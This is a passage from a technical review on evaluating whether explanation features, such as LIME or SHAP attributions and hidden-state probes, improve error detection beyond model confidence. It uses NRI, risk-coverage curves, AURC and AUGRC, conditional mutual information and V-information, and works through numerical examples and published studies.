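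The index ranges from −2 to 2 and ignores the size of each change, so a detector can score well without any new information. In the worked example, a well-calibrated detector based on confidence alone gives error probabilities of 10% and 40%. Suppose a second detector uses the same confidence levels but gives 5% and 60%. It raises the probability for 160 of the 220 errors and lowers it for 540 of the 780 correct predictions, for an NRI of 0.84. The AUROC is still 0.710, but the log loss worsens from 0.464 to 0.509. Kerr also reports simulations in which a useless marker lowered the AUROC on average but produced a positive NRI. A positive NRI is therefore poor evidence that an explanation feature adds anything to confidence.

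## Measuring a gain in selective prediction

Selective prediction comes closer than an AUROC gain of 0.053 to measuring how many mistakes a hospital or a software company would avoid. The system answers only the cases with the lowest error scores, and declines the rest or passes them to a person. The share of cases it answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage.

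### The curve for case B

With confidence alone, the system in case B accepts the 600 high-confidence predictions first. They all have the same score, so it has to pick among them at random, and its expected error rate is 10% at any coverage up to 60%. With confidence and the flag, it starts with the 480 unflagged high-confidence predictions, then adds the other three groups from lowest error rate to highest.

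| Coverage | Error rate, C alone | Error rate, C and X | Errors avoided per 1,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 10% | 6.25% | 18 |
| 56% | 10% | 8.2% | 10 |
| 60% | 10% | 9.3% | 4 |
| 68% | 13.5% | 11.2% | 16 |
| 80% | 17.5% | 16.25% | 10 |
| 100% | 22% | 22% | 0 |

The flag cuts the error rate by more than a third at 48% coverage but barely lowers it at 60%. At 48%, the system can use the flag to replace 96 flagged predictions, 25% of which are wrong, with unflagged ones that are wrong 6.25% of the time. At 60%, the system has already used all the unflagged high-confidence predictions, so it can only swap 80 flagged high-confidence predictions (25% wrong) for 80 unflagged low-confidence ones (20% wrong), which avoids four errors.

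A gain in selective prediction depends on the coverage at which the system operates. Researchers should choose the coverage before they see the results, or show the whole curve, because choosing it afterwards can exaggerate or hide a feature's value.

Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the scores. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that selective accuracy stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of confidence. Recalibrating a single score therefore can't improve its curve unless it changes the ranking.

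### AURC and its weight on confident errors

The most common summary of the curve is the area under it, or AURC, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. A lower AURC is better. In case B, the AURC falls from 0.128 with C alone to 0.103 with C and X.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC is also a weighted error rate. If G is the share of predictions with confidence no higher than a given one, an error on that prediction has the weight

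$$w = -\ln(1-G)$$

The weights average 1 over all predictions, but an error at the median of confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. A confident error counts for more because the system accepts it at almost every coverage, including low coverages with few other accepted predictions.

With n predictions, let r<sub>i</sub> be the rank of prediction *i*, counting up from the least confident. The usual estimate is

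$$\widehat{\text{AURC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i E_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-r_i+1}$$

Zhou and colleagues also derive a second version, with weights −ln(1 − r<sub>i</sub>/(n + 1)), which gives a slightly lower AURC whenever there are any errors. Both estimates are biased in small samples but converge on the true value at a rate of √(ln n / n). In tests on images and product reviews, with samples of 8 to 1,024, both approached the value for the full test set, while an older approximation, SELE, stayed too low.

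The estimated weights are least reliable for the most confident predictions, where they matter most. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, the mean squared error of the weight is about 0.001 for a prediction of median confidence in a sample of 1,000, but it stays above 1 for the most confident prediction, however large the sample.

A few mislabelled examples can therefore change a comparison. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) compares two confidence scores on CIFAR-10, each with its own classifier. One score had the more accurate classifier and ranked errors better, yet its AURC was worse. A handful of its classifier's 446 errors caused this, and the images in the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

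### AUGRC repeats the AUROC result

Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with generalised risk, the share of all predictions that are both accepted and wrong. It equals selective risk times coverage. The area under the generalised risk coverage curve (AUGRC) is the rate of undetected errors averaged over all coverages. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and lower is better.

The choice of measure affects which methods look best. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

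To see how AUGRC relates to AUROC, pick two predictions at random and use the confidence of the second as the cutoff. AUGRC is the chance that the first is wrong and passes the cutoff, which can happen in two ways:

- Both predictions are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)², where acc is the model's accuracy. The first is the more confident half the time.
- The first is wrong and the second is right, which has probability acc(1 − acc). The error is the more confident of the two with probability 1 − AUROC.

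Adding these gives the identity that Traub and colleagues derive:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

Adding explanation features to an error detector does not change the original predictions, so accuracy is the same on both sides of the comparison. The last term cancels, and the reduction in AUGRC is

$$\text{AUGRC}_{C} - \text{AUGRC}_{CX} = \text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})\,\Delta$$

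where Δ is the incremental AUROC from the previous section. In case B this is 0.78 × 0.22 × 0.053, or 0.0091. AUGRC falls from 0.0740 to 0.0649, so the flag saves about nine undetected errors per 1,000 predictions, averaged over all coverages.

When a study reports gains in both AUROC and AUGRC for a fixed model, the two gains are the same result on different scales, so they always have the same sign, even within each bootstrap draw. AUGRC is still useful for expressing an AUROC gain as a number of errors. If a model is 98% accurate, an AUROC gain of 0.05 prevents an average of only one error per 1,000 predictions. AUGRC adds more information when a method also changes the predictions, as averaging over altered copies of an image can, because AUGRC also improves with accuracy.

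AURC has no such identity, so it can capture information that AUROC does not, but it is also more sensitive to individual labels. In a sample of 1,000, relabelling the most confident prediction from right to wrong raises AURC by 0.0075, about 30% of the AURC gain in case B. It raises AUGRC by 0.001, about 11% of the AUGRC gain. A team that plans to answer only its most confident cases would learn more from the risk at its planned coverage than from either area.

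### Intervals for a point on the curve

The grouped bootstrap from the previous section also works for selective risk, with the difference in risk at the chosen coverage replacing the difference in AUROC.

With the group sizes in case B held fixed, the 95% interval for the reduction in risk is 2.1 to 5.4 percentage points at 48% coverage and −0.9 to 2.2 points at 60%. At 60% coverage, measuring the two detectors on separate samples would make the interval about twice as wide, because errors that both detectors accept would no longer cancel.

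Each interval applies to only one coverage level. Someone who searches the curve for the largest gain and reports the interval there will overstate both the gain and its certainty.

### Risk targets, review budgets and costs

Some teams have a maximum error rate instead of a chosen coverage. They can compare how many cases each detector lets them answer within that limit:

| Highest acceptable error rate | Coverage, C alone | Coverage, C and X |
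|---|---|---|
| 8% | none | 55% |
| 10% | 60% | 63% |
| 15% | 72% | 77% |

With C alone, no cutoff achieves an error rate of 8%, because even the high-confidence group is wrong 10% of the time. The cutoff has to come from separate data, because a cutoff that maximizes coverage while just meeting the target in one sample will often miss the target in the next.

Other teams can review only a fixed number of predictions. If they check 320 of the 1,000, they catch 128 errors on average using C alone and 144 using C and X together. If they check 400, they catch 160 and 164. These figures follow from the 68% and 60% rows of the first table, since every error the system doesn't accept goes to a reviewer.

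A team that knows its costs can use them to find the best point on the curve. Suppose a review costs 1 unit and always corrects an error, while an undetected error costs k units. Reviewing a prediction is worthwhile if its probability of error exceeds 1/k. The table gives the total cost per 1,000 predictions when each detector uses its own best cutoff.

| Cost of an undetected error (k) | C alone | C and X | Saving |
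|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 440 (review none) | 440 (review none) | 0 |
| 3 | 580 (review 400) | 548 (review 320) | 32 |
| 8 | 880 (review 400) | 760 (review 520) | 120 |
| 20 | 1,000 (review all) | 1,000 (review all) | 0 |

The flag has no value when errors matter so little that reviewing nothing is best, or so much that reviewing everything is best. Between these extremes, using the better detector may mean reviewing more cases or fewer. When k is 8, comparing both detectors at 60% coverage would show a saving of only 32, because the combined detector works best at 48%.

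The flag is worth computing only if it costs less than it saves, which at k = 8 is 0.12 of a review per prediction. Unlike the risk-coverage curve, this rule needs either accurate probabilities or a cutoff chosen by measuring the total cost on separate data.

### Ye and Durrett's test of attributions

Ye and Durrett's *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) is an early study of this kind with real explanation features. They trained a language model, RoBERTa, on the Wikipedia-based dataset SQuAD to answer questions by selecting a phrase from a passage. They then tested it on three harder datasets. SQuAD-Adv adds a misleading sentence to each passage, TriviaQA uses text from the web, and many HotpotQA questions require several steps of reasoning.

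Their error detector, which they call a calibrator, is a random forest trained on 500 labelled examples from the new dataset. They built it up in stages:

1. The maximum probability alone, with no training.
2. Seven features: the probabilities of the top five answers and the lengths of the passage and answer. This set comes from earlier work by Kamath, Jia and Liang.
3. Those seven plus 78 features that describe the input by segment and part of speech, such as proper nouns in the question.
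4. All 85 plus 78 attribution totals from LIME or SHAP, one for each segment or word category.

The step from stage 3 to stage 4 is the nested comparison. Ye and Durrett scored each detector by the area under the coverage-F1 curve. F1 gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the reference answer, and the curve shows the average F1 among answered questions at each coverage. Subtracting the area from 100 gives an AURC in which each answer's error is 100 − F1, so this measure also puts extra weight on confident errors. The results are averages over 20 random splits into training and test data:

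| Detector | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Seven features | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Adding input features | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| Adding SHAP | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| Adding LIME | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Reported gain from LIME | 6.4 ± 1.4 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 1.6 ± 0.4 |

The intermediate stages matter when measuring what explanations add. On SQuAD-Adv, the LIME detector beats the maximum probability by 13 points, but half of that lead comes from features that involve no explanation. On HotpotQA, the 78 input features made the detector slightly worse, so LIME's lead over the strongest baseline is 1.4 points instead of 1.6.

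The gain again depended on coverage. On SQuAD-Adv, LIME raised F1 by 9.4 points when the system answered a quarter of the questions and by 4.2 points when it answered three-quarters.

SQuAD-Adv probably shows the largest gain because its errors have a common cause. The misleading sentences typically contain the wrong names, so a model that relies on the proper nouns in the question is more likely to be right. The attribution to those proper nouns was the detector's most important feature on SQuAD-Adv, while the top probability was the most important on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

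Such a rule may not work on other datasets. A LIME detector trained on SQuAD-Adv scored 71.4 on HotpotQA, below both the detector without explanations (74.1) and the maximum probability (75.7). Transfer worked better between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where the LIME detector scored more than a point above the maximum probability in both directions.

Ye and Durrett also tested two tasks in which a model judges how a pair of sentences relate. LIME improved the AUC by 0.7 and 1.7 points over the detector without explanations. These results are harder to interpret because both tasks have only two possible answers. A detector that learns the task itself can therefore predict errors by checking whether the model's answer matches its own. On one task, QNLI, the base model was right about half the time, and simple input features raised the AUC from 59.5 to 82.0. The detector probably achieved this by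 solving the task, not by judging how reliable the model's reasoning was.

A team that can retrain the question-answering model may get more from the 500 labels by fine-tuning the model on them and using its maximum probability as the confidence score. This gave areas of 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA, far above those of the LIME detector. The LIME detector was ahead only on TriviaQA, by 78.7 to 77.6.

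### How certain is the gain, and does it come from the explanations?

The ± values are standard deviations over the 20 splits, not standard errors. Each split trains on 500 of SQuAD-Adv's 2,560 altered examples and tests on about 2,060, so any two test sets share about 80% of their questions. Dividing 1.4 by √20 would give a standard error of 0.3, but this treats the splits as independent experiments. The standard deviation can't replace the standard error either, because it mostly measures how much the gain depends on which questions from one fixed pool go into training.

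A paired bootstrap over questions, with both detectors refitted for each draw, would estimate how much the gain varies with new questions. The 6.4-point gain is probably large enough to remain distinguishable from zero. The published spreads are not enough to determine whether the gains of 1.1 and 1.6 points would too. If several altered passages share a question, both the splits and the bootstrap should keep them together.

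It is also unclear whether the gain comes from the attributions or from the extra model runs used to compute them. To explain one answer, Ye and Durrett ran the model on 2,048 partly masked copies of the input, whereas the detector without explanations had the output of a single run. The extra runs show how easily the answer changes when words are missing, which might predict errors whether or not the results are converted into attributions. Even the sum of the SHAP values carries some of this information, because a detector that already has the explained output can subtract the sum from it to get the base value, which here is the model's output on a fully masked input.

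The missing control is a detector that receives simple summaries of the same 2,048 outputs, such as their average probability and how often the answer stayed the same. If this detector performed as well as the LIME detector, the attributions would have added nothing beyond what the extra runs provided.

Later studies offer indirect evidence. *CATFOOD* (Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych, 2023) repeated the approach with SHAP and with explanations that take less compute, some of which use the model's attention weights and need no masked copies. On SQuAD-Adv, SHAP reached an area of 84.3, while the other methods all scored about 78. On TriviaQA, all the methods scored between 70.9 and 72.2. The extra runs may therefore have helped on SQuAD-Adv, though SHAP may just produce better attributions there.

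*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It uses Ye and Durrett's detector with attributions from an amortised model, a network trained to produce explanation scores directly. These attributions gave better accuracy on new datasets than SHAP estimated from 2,000 samples. It is therefore not essential to create many new masked copies of every example, although training the network may require many. The study's baseline gives every word the same attribution. This is a useful control because it removes the explanation but keeps the form of the features.

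### Follow-ups and recent studies

Sachdeva and colleagues report much larger improvements than Ye and Durrett. Adding SHAP features to a confidence-only detector raised the area from 68.5 to 84.3 on SQuAD-Adv, from 58.3 to 71.8 on TriviaQA and from 74.0 to 75.5 on HotpotQA. But they did not test the input features without attributions (stage 3 above), so the attributions may account for only part of the improvement.

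Their main experiment shows how much the gain can shrink when confidence scores predict errors better. They retrained the question-answering model with extra questions written by larger language models. With questions from Flan-UL2, the confidence-only detector improved from 58.3 to 73.2 on TriviaQA, and the gain from SHAP fell from 13.5 points to 2.1. On HotpotQA, a gain of 1.5 became a loss of 0.5. SHAP still added 10.5 points on SQuAD-Adv, down from 15.8.

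Several studies from 2026 address related questions without repeating Ye and Durrett's experiment. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) compares a language model's attributions with those of a conventional model on tables of patient data. A boosted-tree detector using the differences predicted the language model's errors with an AUROC of 0.710, compared with 0.533 for the language model's raw confidence. A logistic regression on such features reached only 0.551. The features also depend on a second model, whose disagreement with the language model might predict errors without any attributions. A fair baseline would be a boosted-tree detector that uses the language model's confidence and both models' predictions.

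Learned detectors can also do worse than confidence. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) tests models on images in which masks hide the parts needed to answer a question. The model's own confidence had an AURC of 0.265, while two learned detectors scored 0.315 and 0.316. At about 50% coverage, the error rate was 27.3% with confidence and 35.9% with either detector.

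*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a probe that reads how a language model's internal activations change from layer to layer on multiple-choice questions. At low coverage, the probe's risk stayed low, while confident errors tended to cause spikes in risk for the maximum softmax probability. But each probe was specific to one model and one task. In preliminary tests on a dataset left out of training, the probe beat the softmax probability in only some cases.

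The detectors in *VERDICT* (2026), a study of extracting information from documents, come close to the nested design. One uses token log-probability statistics and flags for empty fields, and another adds hidden states and features of the image region. *VERDICT* attributes the difference in their performance to the model's internals. But the second detector is also a larger neural network, so some of the difference could come from its size. Training a network of the second detector's size on the first detector's inputs would separate the two effects.

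## Conditional mutual information as a difference in log loss

Conditional mutual information measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about E when C is already known. It depends on the error probabilities themselves, whereas AUROC and the risk-coverage curve depend only on how a detector ranks predictions.

### Entropy and information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is:

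$$H(E) = -\sum_{e} P(E=e)\,\log_2 P(E=e)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. In the worked example, 22% of predictions are wrong, so H(E) is 0.760 bits.

The conditional entropy H(E|C) is the average entropy that remains once C is known. The high-confidence group, with 10% errors, has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and the low-confidence group, with 40% errors, has 0.971. Weighted by 600 and 400 predictions, they average 0.670 bits. Confidence therefore removes 0.090 bits of uncertainty, which is the mutual information I(E;C) = H(E) − H(E|C). The conditional version measures what X removes after C:

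$$I(E;X\mid C) = H(E\mid C) - H(E\mid C,X)$$

*Feature Selection for Efficient Local-to-Global Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2021) computes these quantities by using observed frequencies as probabilities, which statisticians call the plug-in estimate. For the two cases it gives:

| Quantity, in bits | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about E | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Uncertainty left by C | 0.670 | 0.670 |
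| Uncertainty left by C and the flag | 0.670 | 0.635 |
| Information in the flag alone | 0.032 | 0.105 |
| Information in the flag beyond C | 0 | 0.035 |

In case A, confidence already provides all 0.032 bits of the flag's information. In case B, the flag removes about 5% of the uncertainty that remains after accounting for confidence.

### Why this equals a drop in log loss

An ideal detector gives every prediction its true probability of error. Its expected log loss is the conditional entropy of E given its inputs, so the ideal detector that uses C and X has an expected log loss I(E;X|C) lower than the one that uses only C. In case B, log loss falls from 0.4643 to 0.4399 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat equals 1.443 bits, so the drop of 0.0243 nats is the same 0.035 bits.

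*MinShap* (2026) proves that adding features leaves the best achievable log loss unchanged if and only if they are independent of the outcome given the existing features. Conditional mutual information is therefore zero exactly when the null hypothesis holds. The proof also covers squared error and every other strictly proper score, meaning one that only the true probabilities optimise.

The likelihood-ratio statistic follows directly. A saturated regression gives each group its observed error rate, so its average log loss is the plug-in entropy. The earlier formula Λ = 2n(L<sub>C</sub> − L<sub>CX</sub>) then becomes

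$$\Lambda = 2n\,\hat I(E;X\mid C)$$

with the estimate in nats. For case B, 2 × 1,000 × 0.0243 gives the 48.6 found earlier. The link also shows how far chance inflates the plug-in estimate. With two extra coefficients and a useless flag, Λ averages about 2, so the estimate averages 1/n nats, or 0.0014 bits for 1,000 predictions.

In *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023) use the log-loss identity to decide which feature to measure next, such as which test to order for a patient. They prove that the identity holds separately for each set of values already observed. One network predicts the outcome, and a second learns to predict how much each new feature would reduce the loss. The method can then choose the feature that provides the most information per unit of cost.

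A team could use the same approach to generate compute-intensive explanations only where they are likely to help. In case B this would save little computation, because the flag provides nearly as much information at low confidence (0.032 bits) as at high confidence (0.037 bits).

### What real detectors measure

A real detector's probabilities are never exactly right. Its expected log loss on new data is the conditional entropy plus a penalty D, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true error probabilities and the detector's. D is zero for an ideal detector and positive for any other. The difference between two detectors is therefore

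$$L_C - L_{CX} = I(E;X\mid C) + D_C - D_{CX}$$

Each log loss overestimates its corresponding entropy, so a poor confidence-only detector inflates the difference and a poor combined detector deflates it. The difference is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the conditional mutual information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) makes the same point about estimating mutual information from two fitted entropies.

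Case B shows how large these errors can be. Suppose an overconfident baseline gives error probabilities of 5% and 60% instead of 10% and 40%. An overconfident combined detector gives 3%, 10%, 40% and 60% to groups with true rates of 6.25%, 20%, 25% and 45%. The estimates in bits are:

| Combined detector | Ideal baseline | Overconfident baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.035 | 0.100 |
| Overconfident | −0.009 | 0.055 |

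The true value is 0.035 in all four comparisons. The AUROC gain is also the same, 0.053, because overconfidence doesn't change the ranking. Recalibrating both detectors on separate data would fix the estimates in this example, because each detector separates the groups correctly and is wrong only in the probabilities it assigns to them.

Of the two penalties, the baseline's is usually easier to reduce, because C is often only a few numbers and a flexible regression on thousands of predictions can come close to H(E|C). *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) explains that if the baseline entropy is known exactly, the difference is a lower bound on the conditional mutual information. A researcher who wants to show that X adds information should therefore put the most effort into the baseline, so that the remaining error mostly makes the estimate too low.

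*ML-PWS* (2025), a method for time series, derives both losses from one learned model, so it gets a lower bound without needing either entropy. For error detection, the baseline probability at each confidence level would be the combined detector's average probability there. Averaging can't increase the divergence, so D<sub>C</sub> is never larger than D<sub>CX</sub>. With the overconfident combined detector above, the baseline probabilities would be 10.4% and 50%, and the estimate would be 0.002 bits. This is a valid but very loose lower bound, and with a worse detector it could be negative.

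Li and colleagues' experiments show how a poor combined detector can miss information in the hidden states. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen, they got an AUROC gain of 0.029 when a logistic regression used the hidden states. With a small neural network instead, the gain was 0.0045, and the confidence interval included zero. Both tests used the same hidden states and baseline. A neural network can represent more patterns than a logistic regression, so it probably overfitted to the 1,750 questions.

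McAllester and Stratos also prove that, without assumptions about the data, no method can reliably guarantee a lower bound on mutual information above 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples. For 1,000 samples, this is about 27 bits. The limit matters for estimating the information shared by two images or two sentences, but it doesn't restrict error detection, because E has at most 1 bit of entropy. The practical difficulty is fitting good detectors when X has many dimensions. The next section covers this problem, along with nearest-neighbour and neural estimators.

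### Information that a detector can use

An encrypted message contains everything that the original does, but a reader without the key can learn almost nothing from it. Mutual information treats the two as equal because it assumes unlimited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal detector with the best one in a chosen class V, such as all logistic regressions. The V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that any member of the class can reach:

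$$H_{\mathcal V}(E\mid C) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[C](E)\right]$$

The usable information in C, or V-information, is the V-entropy without any input minus the V-entropy with C. If V contains every possible detector, this is ordinary mutual information. The theory requires that a detector in V can always ignore an input, for instance by giving it a weight of zero, so usable information is never negative.

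Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the theory to information beyond a baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to E\mid C) = H_{\mathcal V}(E\mid C) - H_{\mathcal V}(E\mid C,X)$$

Conditional V-information is estimated by comparing the log losses of two nested probes on held-out data. The larger probe receives the new features, and the smaller one receives a vector of zeros in their place. Because the definition restricts probes to a chosen family V, a detector's limited form does not count as an estimation error. Only errors from training on too little data still distort the estimate.

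Hewitt and colleagues argued against the common shortcut of scoring the new features and the baseline separately and subtracting. In case B, the flag alone has 0.105 bits and confidence alone has 0.090. Subtracting the unrounded values gives 0.014, less than half of the correct 0.035. In case A, the shortcut gives −0.059 instead of zero.

Their experiments tested how well linear probes could read a word's part of speech from the layers of ELMo, an early language model. The baseline was ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context. With the shortcut, the first context layer appeared to add 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent loss between layers. Much of the information the second layer seemed to have lost was already in the input layer.

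Xu and colleagues prove that the error in such estimates shrinks roughly as 1/√n for simple classes of detector, but their guarantee is too loose to help with small gains. If probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, its 95% margin for 10,000 predictions is at least 0.36 bits, ten times the value in case B.

An ordinary confidence interval is much narrower. Each test prediction contributes the log of the ratio of the probabilities the two detectors gave its actual outcome. With ideal detectors in case B, a flagged high-confidence error contributes 1.32 bits and an unflagged low-confidence error contributes −1 bit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that these pointwise values can be negative because extra input sometimes makes an individual prediction worse. For 1,000 independent test predictions, the standard error of the average is 0.010 bits, and the 95% interval runs from 0.015 to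 0.055 bits.

### What processing can and cannot add

By the data processing inequality, no calculation on X can increase its mutual information with E. A feature computed from C alone, such as the gradient norm 2(1 − p), therefore adds no information about E beyond C. A calculation can increase usable information, however, because it can turn a pattern that models in V cannot use into one that they can.

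In the earlier example with three confidence levels, C squared has 0 bits of conditional mutual information, but adding it to a linear logistic regression gave Λ = 22.9 on 600 predictions, which is 0.028 bits of usable information. The usable information is above zero only because this V excludes curved functions of C.

Li and colleagues report a more useful kind of processing for the task of recalling catalogue identifiers. They rewrote each identifier as a standalone statement that the identifier exists, and took Qwen's hidden states for that statement. The AUROC of the hidden states alone rose from 0.944 to 0.978, and the gain over the baseline rose from 0.0016 to 0.0043. The rewriting used only text the model had already produced, but a second pass through the model made its knowledge easier to extract with a linear probe.

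The same distinction applies to reasoning text. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) considers a language model that reads an algebra problem and a pupil's answer, then reasons about the pupil's likely misconception. If the model uses only these inputs and random sampling, its reasoning has zero conditional mutual information with the misconception, given the problem and answer. New evidence would have to come from the pupil, for example from written working.

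Despite this result, reasoning text can still help detect errors. C is much coarser than the full input, so text based on the input can add information that C lacks. Also, when a model reasons before it answers, the sampled text affects the answer and therefore E, whereas the pupil's misconception exists before the model writes anything.

Conditioning on the full question and answer instead of C would usually leave no information for the explanation to add. An ideal detector given both could already classify the answer as right or wrong, at least for questions with a settled answer. For most real systems, it is more useful to measure how much an explanation helps a detector of realistic ability.

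### Applications to written explanations

Several studies use conditional V-information to score free-text rationales (explanations in ordinary language). Most of these studies measure information about an answer rather than about whether the answer is wrong, and the two quantities can differ sharply.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, measure what a rationale adds beyond a vacuous one that only combines the question and answer into a sentence. They scored reasoning from the language models GPT-3 and LaMDA on common-sense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA had the higher average score (0.99 versus 0.92). Within each model, scores were distributed similarly for correct and incorrect answers. The rationales supported whichever answer the model gave, so a high score was little help in finding errors.

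A rationale can also score well by giving the answer away. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tested this on yes-or-no questions, where a good measure should rank human-written facts above a sentence that merely states the answer:

| Measure | Human-written facts | Answer stated outright |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conditional V-information | 0.121 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.038 |

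RORA finds the words in a rationale that reveal the answer, creates copies of the rationale with those words changed, and trains the evaluation model to give those words little weight. In error detection, a rationale that restates the model's own answer leaks much less, because the restatement doesn't reveal whether the answer is right. Leakage is again a problem if the rationale's author knew the correct answer.

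Length is another possible confound. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found a correlation of 0.895 between the usable information in rationales and their average length across datasets for different kinds of tasks. A correlation across a few datasets doesn't show that length explains the information within any one of them. But length is easy to compute, so a study of reasoning text should include it in the baseline.

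*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) measures a model's uncertainty about the correct answer after each reasoning step and treats each drop as information gained. This estimate relies on the model's own probabilities. Uncertainty can fall because the model settles on a wrong answer, so a drop is weaker evidence than a lower log loss on the true outcome.

### Synergy: useless alone, informative with confidence

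In case B, knowing C reduced the flag's information from 0.105 bits to 0.035, because part of it overlapped with confidence. Knowing C can also increase a feature's information, which is called synergy. The first section's example of a flag whose effects cancel overall is a case of this. Suppose the flag marks answers with unusually short reasoning, which might signal a skipped check when the model is confident, while long reasoning might signal confusion when it is not:

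| Group | Predictions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence, flagged | 250 | 50 (20%) |
| High confidence, not flagged | 250 | 10 (4%) |
| Low confidence, flagged | 250 | 80 (32%) |
| Low confidence, not flagged | 250 | 120 (48%) |

Flagged and unflagged predictions are both wrong 26% of the time, so the flag alone provides 0 bits of information about errors and has an AUROC of 0.5. Once confidence is known, the flag provides 0.033 bits. The AUROC rises from 0.682 with confidence alone to 0.734 with confidence and the flag together.

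A nested regression can miss this information if it omits the product of C and X. In these data, the flag's opposite effects at the two confidence levels cancel exactly, so a logistic regression on C and X alone gives the flag a coefficient of zero, and Λ is zero. Adding the product gives Λ = 46.2 on two degrees of freedom. The flag has 0.033 bits of conditional mutual information but no usable information for regressions without a product term.

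### Why bits do not determine practical value

Lowering conditional entropy doesn't always lower the smallest error rate a classifier can achieve. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) treats the two as equivalent, but the bounds it cites don't support this. In case B, they place the error rate of the best yes-or-no guess about E between 16% and 32% once the flag is known. The actual rate is 22% with or without the flag, because no group of predictions is wrong more than half the time, so the best guess is always that the prediction is right.

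Two features with the same number of bits can also help in different situations. Compare the flag in case B with a rare flag that marks 25 of the 160 low-confidence errors and nothing else. The savings use the earlier cost rule, in which a review costs 1 unit:

| Per 1,000 predictions | Flag in case B | Rare flag |
|---|---|---|
| Information beyond C | 0.035 bits | 0.035 bits |
| Drop in mean squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0096 |
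| Gain in AUROC | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| Saving if an undetected error costs 2 | 0 | 25 |
| Saving if an undetected error costs 8 | 120 | 0 |

The rare flag identifies a few errors with certainty, so it helps when only near-certain errors are worth reviewing. When errors are serious, the team would review every low-confidence prediction anyway, so the rare flag doesn't change which predictions it reviews. The flag in case B marks riskier predictions in the high-confidence group, which the team would otherwise have accepted.

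*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) describes how any loss function defines its own measure of information, with log loss giving Shannon's. A team that knows its costs can therefore measure the drop in expected cost directly.

The drop also has to be measured with the detector the team will use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems, each with 1 bit of usable information about a yes-or-no outcome, where one is never wrong and the other is wrong half the time. They can differ this much because usable information describes the best predictor in a class, which may not be the one a system runs.

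## Estimators and independence tests for high-dimensional features

Counting errors in groups, as in the worked example, fails when X has thousands of dimensions. No two predictions share the same 2,000 activations, so each prediction is its own group, with an error rate of 0% or 100%. The plug-in estimate would then be 0.670 bits, which is all the uncertainty about errors that remains after accounting for confidence, even if the activations were random noise.

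Estimators for high-dimensional features either compare each prediction with its nearest neighbours or train a neural network. Researchers who only need to know whether the added information is zero can test for conditional independence instead.

### Nearest-neighbour estimators

The standard method dates from 2004, when Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replaced groups with distances between points. The input is N pairs of continuous values (x, y), each of which may have several dimensions. The method has three steps:

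1. For each pair, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two pairs is the larger of their distance in x and their distance in y.
2. Count the other points that are closer than this in x alone (n<sub>x</sub>) and in y alone (n<sub>y</sub>).
3. Average over all pairs:

$$\hat I(X;Y) = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_y+1) \big\rangle$$

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If x and y are strongly related, points that are close in one are usually close in the other, so the counts are small and the estimate is large.

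The method assumes that the density of the data is roughly uniform within the chosen distance. Using the same distance for every count makes the errors from this assumption partly cancel. In simulations, the estimate was zero on average whenever x and y were independent, though Kraskov and colleagues could not prove that this always holds. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016) later proved in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* that the estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows.

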